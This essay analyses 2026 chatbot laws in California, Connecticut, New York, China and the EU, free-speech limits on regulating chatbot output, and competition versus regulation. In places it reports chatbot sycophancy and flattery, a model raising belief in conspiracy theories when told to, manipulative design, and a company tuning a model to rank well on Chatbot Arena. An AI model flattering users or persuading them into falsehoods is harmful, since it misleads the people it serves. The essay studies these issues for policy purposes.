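A language model generates its answers partly at random, so no company can guarantee that its chatbot will never produce a sentence the law forbids. Legislators therefore have to decide whether to judge a company by its precautions or by its chatbot's output.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026, after Tobey and colleagues had made their count. The law requires companies that allow children to use a companion chatbot to take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). These include claiming to have emotions, simulating romantic interest, suggesting that the child should return often, encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and giving "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context".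 Companies must also assess the risks before each release and undergo independent audits from 2029, or from 2032 if their annual revenue is below $500 million.

The law's main duties begin on 1 July 2027. It also deletes California's existing rules for users known to be minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break, but does not delay the deletion until then. Children in California will therefore apparently have less protection in the first half of 2027 than they have now.

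Connecticut considered a stricter test. Connecticut General Assembly's *Substitute Bill No. 5* (2026) would have prohibited offering a companion to a minor if it was "reasonably foreseeable" that the companion was "capable of" any of the listed behaviours. Tobey and colleagues describe this as the state's law, but the legislature replaced the provision before passing the bill. Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) instead requires measures that "meet or exceed industry standards". This is closer to California's test, but its weakness is that the industry can influence its own standard.

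A capability test is close to a ban. Suppose a chatbot has two million conversations with teenagers a month and produces a forbidden reply in one of every 100,000. It will produce about 20 such replies a month. A company that tests its model, investigates each forbidden reply and keeps lowering the rate could satisfy a rule requiring reasonable measures. Under a capability test, it would be in breach before the first such reply, because the model can foreseeably produce one. California's legislature passed a "foreseeably capable" test in *AB 1064* (2025), but Governor Newsom vetoed it, partly because he feared that it would keep minors off these products entirely.

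Connecticut also dropped the clause in its earlier bill that dealt most directly with belief, "prioritizing validation of the user's beliefs, preferences or desires over factual accuracy". The act restricts only excessive praise, as one of several manipulative techniques "intended to extend interaction". A companion chatbot may break this rule by telling a teenager she is brilliant, but probably not by calmly agreeing with her that vaccines cause autism, which does more damage to what she believes. An earlier draft of California's law similarly defined "sycophantic" in terms of validating a user's preferences or desires, according to the California State Assembly, but the final law has no such definition.

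### What New York prohibits

New York's new law judges output. Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that companies may not provide to minors. Several concern plain dangers, such as promoting suicide or self-harm, sexual content, and encouraging children to keep secrets or avoid getting help. The attorney general can add others by regulation. The restrictions that bear most on belief cover output that:

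- suggests the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions
- implies a personal or professional relationship with the user, or the role of an authority figure
- presents something as the chatbot's personal opinion, or makes an emotional appeal
- engages in flattery or sycophancy
- asks about the user's emotions without being prompted
- uses health or personal information from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours ago

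The law does not define "flattery", "sycophancy" or "session". In January the bill restricted only flattery that took priority over the user's safety, as New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026) shows, but the signed version has no such limit. A feature counts as unsafe if it generates a listed output "at any point" in an interaction, so one bad reply may be enough. If each of the 20 monthly replies in the example above counted as a violation, the maximum penalty of $25,000 each would total $500,000 a month. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. An earlier version would also have let individuals sue for punitive damages, according to Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*.

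Despite its title, the law covers any generative AI system that converses in natural language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", which describes ChatGPT as well as companion chatbots. Tools for customer service, research or technical help are exempt only if they cannot respond on other subjects, and a general assistant can discuss almost anything. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, reads the law the same way and adds that the duty also applies to a business that runs another company's model behind its own chat window.

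Adults must also pass an age check or use the children's version. A company must use an approved method to establish that a user is not a minor before it provides the restricted features. Clicking "I am over 18" doesn't count, although a company may accept someone's word that they are under 18. The company must offer more than one method, and at least one must either require no government identification or keep the user anonymous to the company. In most cases, it must delete the information immediately after the check.

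| Law | What puts a company in breach |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulation that materially distorts a decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm |
| California, SB 1119 | Failing to take reasonable measures against the listed behaviour |
| Connecticut, as enacted | Measures that fall below industry standards |
| Connecticut, earlier bill | Offering a chatbot that is foreseeably capable of the listed behaviour |
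| New York, S9051B | Providing a feature that generates a listed output at any point |

### A tutor that remembers

A maths tutor built on a general model might praise a 15-year-old's work and remember that she was afraid of failing. In New York it would be exempt only if it could discuss nothing but maths and a court accepted tutoring as research or technical help. In California it would count as a companion if it could meet a user's social needs, which a tutor that talks about her fears arguably can.

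| What the tutor writes | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| "Well done, you spotted the missing case" | Lawful, unless all praise is flattery | Lawful, because the praise fits the work |
| "You're the cleverest student I've ever taught" | Flattery, and implies a professional relationship | Probably excessive praise |
| "On Monday you were scared of failing. How do you feel today?" | Uses an old confidence and asks an unprompted question about emotions | Allowed only if a parent has turned memory on, and must not encourage emotional reliance |
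| "Last week you mixed up sine and cosine" | Unclear, since "matters personal to the user" has no definition | Probably allowed as information for educational settings |

The third reply shows the difference best. A good human teacher might say the same thing, and a student might work better as a result. In New York, the tutor could not say it even if the girl and her parents both wanted it to. In California, such memory is off by default for her age, but a parent can turn it on. For users aged 16 or 17, a company can enable more memory itself if it has effective safeguards.

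The two laws also treat an isolated mistake differently. If the tutor called her the cleverest student ever just once in a year, the California company could point to its tests and training, while the New York company would have to rely on the attorney general's discretion. Connecticut avoids much of this uncertainty by exempting narrow educational tools that schools use for specific learning objectives, provided they do not offer open-ended companionship.

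A cautious company would probably build a tutor that comments only on a student's work, not on the student. The student may not lose much, because she learns more from "your proof works, since you checked zero separately" than from being called clever.

### China's rules for every age

At the end of December 2025, China published a draft regulation aimed at addiction and other psychological harm from humanlike AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that its effect would depend on whether it covered only companion chatbots or virtually all chatbots. Five agencies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They apply to services that offer the public continuing emotional interaction in imitation of a person's character, thinking and way of communicating, according to a Japanese translation published by the law firm City-Yuwa (*人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026).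 The word "continuing" should exclude an assistant that apologises for a mistake, but it leaves unclear whether the measures cover a general chatbot that some people use as a friend.

The law firm Latham & Watkins lists emotional dependency, psychological harm and the exploitation of vulnerable users as the risks that prompted the measures. *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* (Duball) reports that providers can be liable if they do not comply. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, a Chinese legal article, criticise the measures for their definitions and for identifying vulnerable people too crudely. They would also take a user's mental state into account. That would direct protection to the adults who need it most, but companies would have to infer users' mental states, which are very private.

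The measures also serve state aims. Their first article lists national security and the public interest alongside users' rights, so a provider may have to protect the government's interests as well as the user's judgment.

### What the limits cost

Chatbots sometimes persuade people out of false beliefs, and few people have a friend patient and well-informed enough to do the same. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in three rounds of conversation. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 99.2% as true and none as false.

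Chatbots can promote conspiracy theories as well as debunk them. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues asked 2,724 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o. When told to argue for the theory, the model raised belief about as much as it lowered belief when told to argue against it. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. Such an instruction is a better remedy than a ban on persuasion because the model can still debunk false theories. It would probably help less on ordinary political questions, where a chatbot can mislead by choosing only the true facts that suit one side.

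None of the state laws prohibits debunking as such. A chatbot in New York may tell a teenager that the moon landings happened and explain the evidence, provided it doesn't present this as its own opinion or appeal to her emotions. But a cautious provider might have its chatbot give a bland list of views instead of an argument, and such a list would not have changed many minds in the experiment.

Many people also want a warm chatbot. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less effusive GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored the old model for paying customers. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. ITIF's *AI Companions Risk Over Regulation with State Legislation* (2025) argues that many bills consider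 only the risks of companions, though adults can also benefit from them. But relief from a conversation doesn't show that months of companionship are good for someone. In a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI with 981 participants, people who used a chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, though this may be because lonely people used it more.

Age checks reduce privacy because people must prove their age before asking a private question. New York's rules on choice and deletion reduce this risk. Checks can also be wrong. If a face scan mistook 3% of a million adults for children, 30,000 people would get the restricted version until they tried another method. California lets a company skip the age check if it gives everyone the children's protections, including a default limit of two hours a day that it can lift only for people it knows to be adults. Few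 companies that offer general assistants are likely to choose this option.

Restricting memory can be dangerous. Brinsa repeats an example from the Future of Privacy Forum in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar containing peanuts. New York's rule may stop the chatbot from using the allergy to warn the child. The same would apply to an adult who skipped the age check. If the man with the painkiller had mentioned his blood pressure tablets on Monday, the chatbot might not be allowed to consider them on Wednesday. An exception for information that prevents physical harm would solve this, and California's definition of memory already has one for children's safety.

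Vague terms push companies towards removing whole features. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that the Business Council of New York State warned in May that the bill "would effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools. Trade groups often make such predictions, and the New York law has not yet taken effect. But companies do withdraw products when the risk looks too high. In November 2025 Character.AI, a companion service facing lawsuits from families, stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations. Parents may welcome such a ban, but a legislature that wants one should vote for it openly rather than cause it with an undefined word such as "flattery".

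### Why children get more protection than adults

Most of the state laws require a notice and a crisis line for adults, and restrict the chatbot's design for children. One reason is that adults are presumed free to choose their own company, which does not apply in the same way to a 13-year-old. Another is that the best-known cases concern teenagers. California named SB 1119 "Adam's Law", and the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged part in his death. Limits on what a chatbot may say to adults would also face a harder constitutional challenge.

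In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, Xin (2026) argues that American law treats artificial intimacy as a matter of individual choice and steps in mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm, whereas China's rules treat users as vulnerable and try to build social values into the product. The legal journal Just Security argues that the United States should also treat emotional dependency as a risk at any age.

Most of the American limits protect children, but most of the experimental evidence comes from adults. De Freitas and colleagues studied manipulative farewells in adults, and the experiments on sycophancy and persuasion also recruited adults. Children are plausibly more susceptible to these tactics, but adults clearly respond to them too.

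Ordinary consumer law gives American adults some protection. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults. Such cases may take years, and they require a deceptive or unfair practice. A company can dispute that something as ordinary as praise qualifies.

The presumption in favour of adult choice protects some chatbot features more than others. It protects, for example, a man's choice to pay for a companion that he knows will tell him he is wonderful. A chatbot that falsely claims to be a therapist gets no such protection, because he can't choose well on false information, and neither does one that tries to make him feel guilty when he says goodbye, because he has already chosen to leave. Sycophancy in a general assistant is a harder case, because most users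 like it but haven't asked for it and can't easily see it. A setting for blunter answers would respect users' choice better than a ban, provided the provider tested whether the chatbot then disagreed with users when they were wrong.

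## Free speech, official truth and the case for relying on competition

From January, New York will forbid chatbots from giving children personal opinions. Even if the rule worked as intended, many Americans would object that a state should not decide what a program may tell its users. Other critics fear that a government that can regulate false answers will end up deciding what is true, and others think rival sources correct errors better than officials can. These objections apply to almost any guardrail, but are much stronger against some than others.

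### Whose speech a chatbot's answer is

The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops American governments from restricting speech without a strong reason. Software has no constitutional rights, so a provider that invokes the amendment has to show whose freedom a rule would limit. It can argue that the rule limits its own freedom, because training and instructing a model involves editorial choices like a newspaper's. It can also point to its users, who write with the chatbot's help and have a right to receive information. The Supreme Court relied on this right in 1965 when it struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

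*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested these claims. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the companion service Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had used it, died by suicide. The company argued that listeners have a right to receive speech "regardless of its source", according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. Garcia, who called the chatbot's output "probabilistic computations", replied that this right depends on a human speaker and that nobody in the case claimed the chatbot's words as their own, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*.

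In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the case go ahead. Courthouse News quotes her as saying she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", because the company had compared chatbots to other media without explaining why words that a model strings together count as speech. But she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive those words, according to a report republished by the Free Speech Center. The parties settled before an appeals court could review the order, which does not bind other judges.

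Free-speech advocates criticised the ruling. FIRE, a campaign group, calls the judge's analysis "cursory" in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) is just as critical. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI output is speech, not conduct, and that protecting it is better than letting officials decide what a model may say. These critics are probably right that the First Amendment applies. A state that banned chatbots from criticising its governor would violate readers' rights, even though no human had written the criticism.

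However, speakers protected by free speech law can be held liable for what they say. Newspapers have as much protection as anyone, and they still lose defamation cases. How far free speech protects chatbot companies remains in dispute. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes a pending case in which a woman alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University.

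### Requiring a notice and controlling an answer

A law that requires a company to state a fact about its product usually has a better chance in court than one that dictates what the product may say. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that the result can depend on which test the judge applies.

| Test | When it usually applies | What the government has to show |
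|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | A required commercial notice that is purely factual and uncontroversial | The notice is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |
| *Central Hudson* | Other rules on commercial speech | The rule directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Rules on the content of other speech | The rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which governments can rarely show |

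In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to make a lawyer who advertised "no win, no fee" terms disclose that losing clients might still owe costs. Courts apply an easier test to required notices that are uncontroversial, and most notices that qualify survive. But in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court struck down a California law that required pregnancy centres opposed to abortion to post notices about services. It held that the easier test did not apply because abortion is a controversial topic.

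Companies now argue that many kinds of warnings are controversial. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld a city's rule requiring shops to tell customers about radiation guidelines for mobile phones. Later rulings went against cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate and for acrylamide, a chemical in fried food, because scientists disagreed about the risk. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges are warier of notices implying that a product is harmful than of notices explaining how it works.

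On that reading, "You are chatting with an AI system" is fairly safe. A notice that a shopping assistant favours its owner's products should be too, because it reports the company's own instructions. Even "answers may be wrong" is hard to call controversial when the companies already print it. A state-written warning that chatbots damage teenagers' mental health would be much more vulnerable. In November 2025 a judge halted Colorado's requirement for similar warnings on social media after the trade group NetChoice (2025) challenged it, and the state appealed. NetChoice (2026) has since challenged Minnesota's warnings, quoting the Supreme Court's statement this year that no official may "command our tongues or silence our voices". *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) reports that the group sued New York on 13 November over its warnings.

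Political chatbots need separate treatment because a campaign's message is not commercial speech. But in *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld rules requiring certain political advertisements to name who paid for them. That ruling supports requiring the imaginary tram campaign to name its sponsor, but it gives less support for requiring the campaign to publish its chatbot's full instructions.

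An accuracy standard is harder to defend than any of these notices. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving a military medal, holding that falsehood alone does not remove constitutional protection. A fine for every wrong answer would conflict with that ruling. Defamation and fraud laws punish falsehoods that do harm, so compensating someone who ended up in hospital because of a careless answer would be easier to justify.

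Courts could uphold or block limits on persuasive design. Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025) reports that a judge blocked a ban on features that social media companies know can do harm, because it covered too much protected speech. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a judge refused to block a law on addictive feeds for minors, regarding a personalised feed as a "mirror" of the user's interests and not as speech. A flattering chatbot also mirrors its user, but in sentences it composes. New York's rule against opinions therefore looks like a limit on content, while a daily time limit looks more like a limit on a product.

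### What xAI's lawsuits have tested so far

xAI, the maker of Grok, has brought the most relevant cases of 2026. *X.AI v. Bonta* challenges a California law that makes developers publish a summary of the data they used to train their models. The summary has to cover twelve topics, including where the data came from, whether the developer bought them and whether they include personal information. xAI argued that California was trying to influence its models' answers by targeting the data that goes into them.

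On 4 March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his decision at length. He found nothing in the law that controlled a model's answers, and noted that before relying on a model, someone might reasonably want to know whether it was trained on medical data. He therefore treated the summary as commercial speech. But he applied the *Central Hudson* test rather than *Zauderer*, which is easier for the state to meet, and saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win once both sides had produced evidence.

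xAI has appealed. California told the appeals court in July that the law covers "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation, supports a relaxed test for laws that give consumers accurate information about products. Its position shows that free-speech advocates do not all oppose disclosure.

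The choice of test would matter for chatbot notices because *Central Hudson* requires a rule to advance its aim directly. A state defending purpose disclosure could cite the British experiment in which a card revealing a chatbot's aim halved the chatbot's persuasive effect. The same experiment would weaken the argument that an identity label makes people less persuadable, since the label made no measurable difference. A state defending an identity label would do better to argue that it prevents impersonation.

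xAI also challenged Minnesota's ban on software that creates fake nude images of people. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026) reports that a judge refused to suspend the ban in September, mainly because the company had waited three months to sue. The decision therefore gives little guidance on free speech, and neither of these laws limits what a chatbot may say in ordinary conversation, as New York's will.

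### The European balance

European judges start from Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the freedom to receive and impart information. It allows restrictions that are set out in law and necessary in a democratic society for purposes such as protecting health or other people's reputations. Courts ask whether a restriction is proportionate to its purpose. The Munich court, which viewed Google's summary as commercial activity, could weigh Google's interests against the publishers' without first deciding whether software output counts as speech.

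This makes most guardrails easier to defend in Europe, including accuracy duties that an American court might strike down. It also gives people less certainty, because a government can nearly always name a legitimate purpose, so much depends on how carefully judges examine whether the rule is necessary.

### Who decides what is true

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, show how a duty to be accurate can become a duty to agree with the government. Zhang (2024), in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, quotes Article 4(1), which requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that harms the nation's image, incites subversion or undermines national unity. The same article prohibits "false or harmful information". A provider could not make a statement damaging to the government lawful by showing that it is true.

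A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 turns these duties into a test. Providers prepare at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of a sample of answers must be acceptable. The standard also caps refusals at 5% on a separate set of questions that models should answer, to stop them from refusing everything. A well-designed accuracy test in a democracy might look very similar. The danger comes from who decides which answers are acceptable and whether anyone can challenge those decisions. China has since added mandatory labels on AI-generated content, from September 2025, and measures on humanlike chatbots this year.

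The United States has a much narrower policy. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful about facts, acknowledge uncertainty and avoid favouring "ideological dogmas". The order's main example of a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion. Guidance from the White House budget office in December 2025 gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. It relies largely on documents from the seller and a way for users to report bad answers.

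A company that loses a federal contract can still sell its chatbot to everyone else, and an American may build one that contradicts the president on every subject. That makes the order far less dangerous than a law that covers all providers. But applying standards of truthfulness and neutrality requires officials to make controversial judgments, and this order names one side's ideas as the problem. A company that sells the same model to agencies and the public may also adjust it for everyone.

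xAI makes the same accusation against a Democratic-led state. It is suing over a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which it describes as an effort to "embed the State's preferred views" in AI, according to Mealey's' *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (2026). A power over truth will eventually pass to people whom its authors distrust, whichever party creates it.

Honest officials also make mistakes. In March 2020 the World Health Organization stated as fact that COVID-19 was not airborne, but later accepted that the virus spreads through the air. A regulator that fined companies when their chatbots contradicted official health advice would have penalized some correct answers.

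An independent regulator would be safer than a minister, especially if its members had fixed terms, it had to publish its reasons and courts could overrule it. But legal independence may not hold in practice. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, was designed to be independent of the White House, yet President Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in March 2025.

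Rules on process reduce the danger further. A regulator can check whether a provider tested its chatbot, kept records and corrected reported errors without ruling on any contested claim. The open procedures that Wachter and colleagues propose follow the same principle. But process rules can still depend on a judgment about what is true. When Italy accepted DeepSeek's promise to give priority to authoritative sources, somebody had to decide which sources were authoritative, and a Chinese company has reasons to choose different ones than an Italian librarian would.

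Where a regulator has to judge chatbots' answers, it can stick to settled matters such as the maximum dose on an approved drug label, the text of a law or the date of an election. It could publish each reference answer and its source after the test, and let providers dispute it. It should also judge an answer by the evidence available when the chatbot gave it. These limits would leave many harmful one-sided answers untouched. That is a real drawback, but it seems acceptable because other sources can challenge a company's slant more easily than one the law requires.

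### Letting rival sources correct errors

Zhang would go further and leave most false answers to the market. He compares current fears about chatbots to early fears that radio would distort Americans' beliefs and damage democracy. Regulators responded to radio with the fairness doctrine, which made broadcasters cover public issues and present them in a balanced way. They repealed it in 1987, after the growth of radio and television had given audiences many more sources. Zhang finds a similar pattern in the rules for cable television and broadband, and concludes that policymakers tend to exaggerate the risks of a new medium and later rely on competition.

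Zhang argues that regulation can also create the problem it is meant to solve. Compliance costs keep new companies out, the market becomes more concentrated, and politicians respond with harsher rules. Large companies that understand the technology better than their regulators do may then shape those rules to protect themselves. He cites research finding that the GDPR made digital markets more concentrated.

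Zhang argues that chatbot companies compete with one another and users can switch easily, so a provider whose answers get worse should lose customers. New entrants can train on public text, so they depend less on a large existing audience than a new search engine would. American regulators had concluded that two rival broadband networks could be enough to keep each other in check, and Zhang counted more than ten products competing with ChatGPT in early 2024. He sees ChatGPT's warning about mistakes, which no law required, as a sign that competitive pressure works.

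Chatbots also compete with search engines, newspapers, websites and television, so a user who doubts an answer can look elsewhere. Zhang cites evidence that people mostly turned to trustworthy news outlets during the COVID-19 pandemic, even though traffic to unreliable ones rose. He argues that only some users need to be critical, because companies need to keep them.

Zhang therefore rejects bans on categories of content, licences for chatbots, official control of training data and duties to respond to every complaint. But he supports well-designed rules on transparency, traceability and audits, because they help people compare products, and he accepts that markets may fail to protect privacy and copyright. He would also let courts award damages for real harm, using Learned Hand's test of reasonable care.

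This is a good argument against heavy licensing, and given the history, regulators should be modest. The argument is weaker on hallucinations, because it assumes that users can tell when answers are bad. Zhang says competitive pressure depends on whether "critical users can recognize the output degradation", and believes that they easily can. But the people Warren and colleagues tested rated right answers barely higher than wrong ones. A patient who recovers slowly because of a chatbot's bad advice may never suspect the chatbot.

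Careful users protect others only when a company fixes the errors they report. They cannot correct an answer that only the person who asked has seen. A man who asks a chatbot about taking a painkiller with another drug gains nothing from a stranger's care unless the stranger asked about the same two drugs.

Consulting a second chatbot helps most when the two make different mistakes. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on only 1% of questions, and comparing their answers exposes 90% of each one's errors. But if half of each one's errors come from falsehoods common in the text both learned from, both are wrong on at least 5% of questions, and comparing their answers exposes at most half of each one's errors. Full Fact's test, in which several chatbots repeated the same circulating falsehoods, suggests that shared errors are a real problem.

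The market has also changed since Zhang wrote. Concentration is not yet severe among developers, because there are still many good models, including free ones that anyone can download. It is more worrying among the services people use. People who see Google's AI Overviews, for example, never chose them over a rival. If the summaries also take readers away from news sites, they weaken the outside sources that are supposed to correct them.

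Competition may also reward the wrong qualities, since people tend to prefer sycophantic answers. Loring and Ramsden (2026), in *Does Your Chatbot Have Trust Issues?*, cite the department store Macy's, where customers who used the shopping chatbot spent 400% more than those who did not. The difference may arise because keen shoppers are more likely to use the chatbot, but a company that sees such a figure has little reason to make its chatbot less persuasive.

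Even Chatbot Arena, Zhang's example of healthy rivalry, ranks models by which answers people like rather than by accuracy. Visitors to the website compare answers and vote for the better one, and the votes produce a public ranking. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model that it had tuned for conversation. That version came second, while the one Meta released to the public ranked far lower. To make companies compete on accuracy, someone has to measure it and publish the results, which fits Zhang's own support for transparency and audits.

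### Fifty states or one national rule

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills introduced in 37 US states in 2026, up from an earlier count of nearly 100. Most bills never become law, but twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by September, and those laws already differ on which products they cover, how often notices must appear and what counts as a breach.

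Those differences cost small developers the most per user. Suppose adapting a chatbot to each state's law costs $20,000 in legal advice and programming, or $240,000 for twelve states. A company with 200 million users would pay about a tenth of a cent per user, while one with 20,000 users would pay $12. The smaller company could instead follow the strictest law everywhere or leave some states. Either way, its customers might lose features that their own states haven't banned.

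Large companies also complain about the patchwork of state laws, but they can influence it. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies have tried to write state rules that exempt some of their main products. This supports Zhang's warning about companies shaping regulation, though lobbyists would have even more to gain from influencing a single national law.

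Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) explains that President Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, sets up a process for discouraging, challenging and potentially overriding state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the government needs Congress or the courts to override one. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI rules. The order proposes a national law that should not override child safety rules, which would leave many of the limits on companion chatbots in place.

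The order also directs the FTC to explain when a state law that makes companies alter "truthful outputs" conflicts with the federal ban on deception. This raises the problem of official truth again, because somebody would have to decide which outputs were truthful before they were altered.

In April the federal government joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department argued that the law violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it makes companies prevent unintended differences between groups while permitting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that Colorado's own governor and attorney general had complained about a "state-by-state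 patchwork". AI Law Wiki (2026) reports that enforcement is on hold and describes a compromise bill.

Overriding state AI laws would not end the patchwork, because states can also use their ordinary consumer laws. In January, Kentucky became the first state to sue over chatbot harm, a month after 42 attorneys general urged companies to curb sycophantic and delusional answers (Bloomberg Government, *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit*, 2026). The eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October filed separately but used the same lawyers and many identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Their claims rest on existing laws against unfair and deceptive practices (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). Scribner (2026), discussing Florida's case against OpenAI in *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT*, observes that states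 can already restrict who uses AI and what it does.

The FTC has similar powers nationally. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive commercial practices, and Loring and Ramsden expect it to apply when a chatbot's design misleads users or a company omits important information about the chatbot's limits. In September 2025 the commission began an inquiry into chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. A subpoena demands evidence and does not mean the commission has found that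 anyone broke the law.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can police companies' claims about accuracy without ruling on individual chatbot answers. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when tests put the figure at 53%. The FTC could treat a chatbot's advertised accuracy the same way. This avoids most of the danger of official truth, because the company chooses the claim and the regulator only checks it. But a provider that promises nothing specific is hard to act against, and companies learn what the law requires only as cases end.

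A single national rule would give small developers one set of definitions and notices to follow, but it would also end useful experiments by the states. California and Connecticut judge companies by their precautions, while New York judges them by what their chatbots say. Within a few years, researchers could compare how well children fare under each approach and how many services withdraw. If Congress chose one approach now, it would do so without that evidence, and any mistake would apply nationwide.

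Congress could keep some of both advantages by standardising the definitions and the basic notice while leaving states free to set stricter rules for children. It could also let state attorneys general enforce the national rules, as they already can under the federal law on children's online privacy. Small developers would still face some differences between states, but they could use the same basic notice, such as "You are chatting with an AI system", in all of them.
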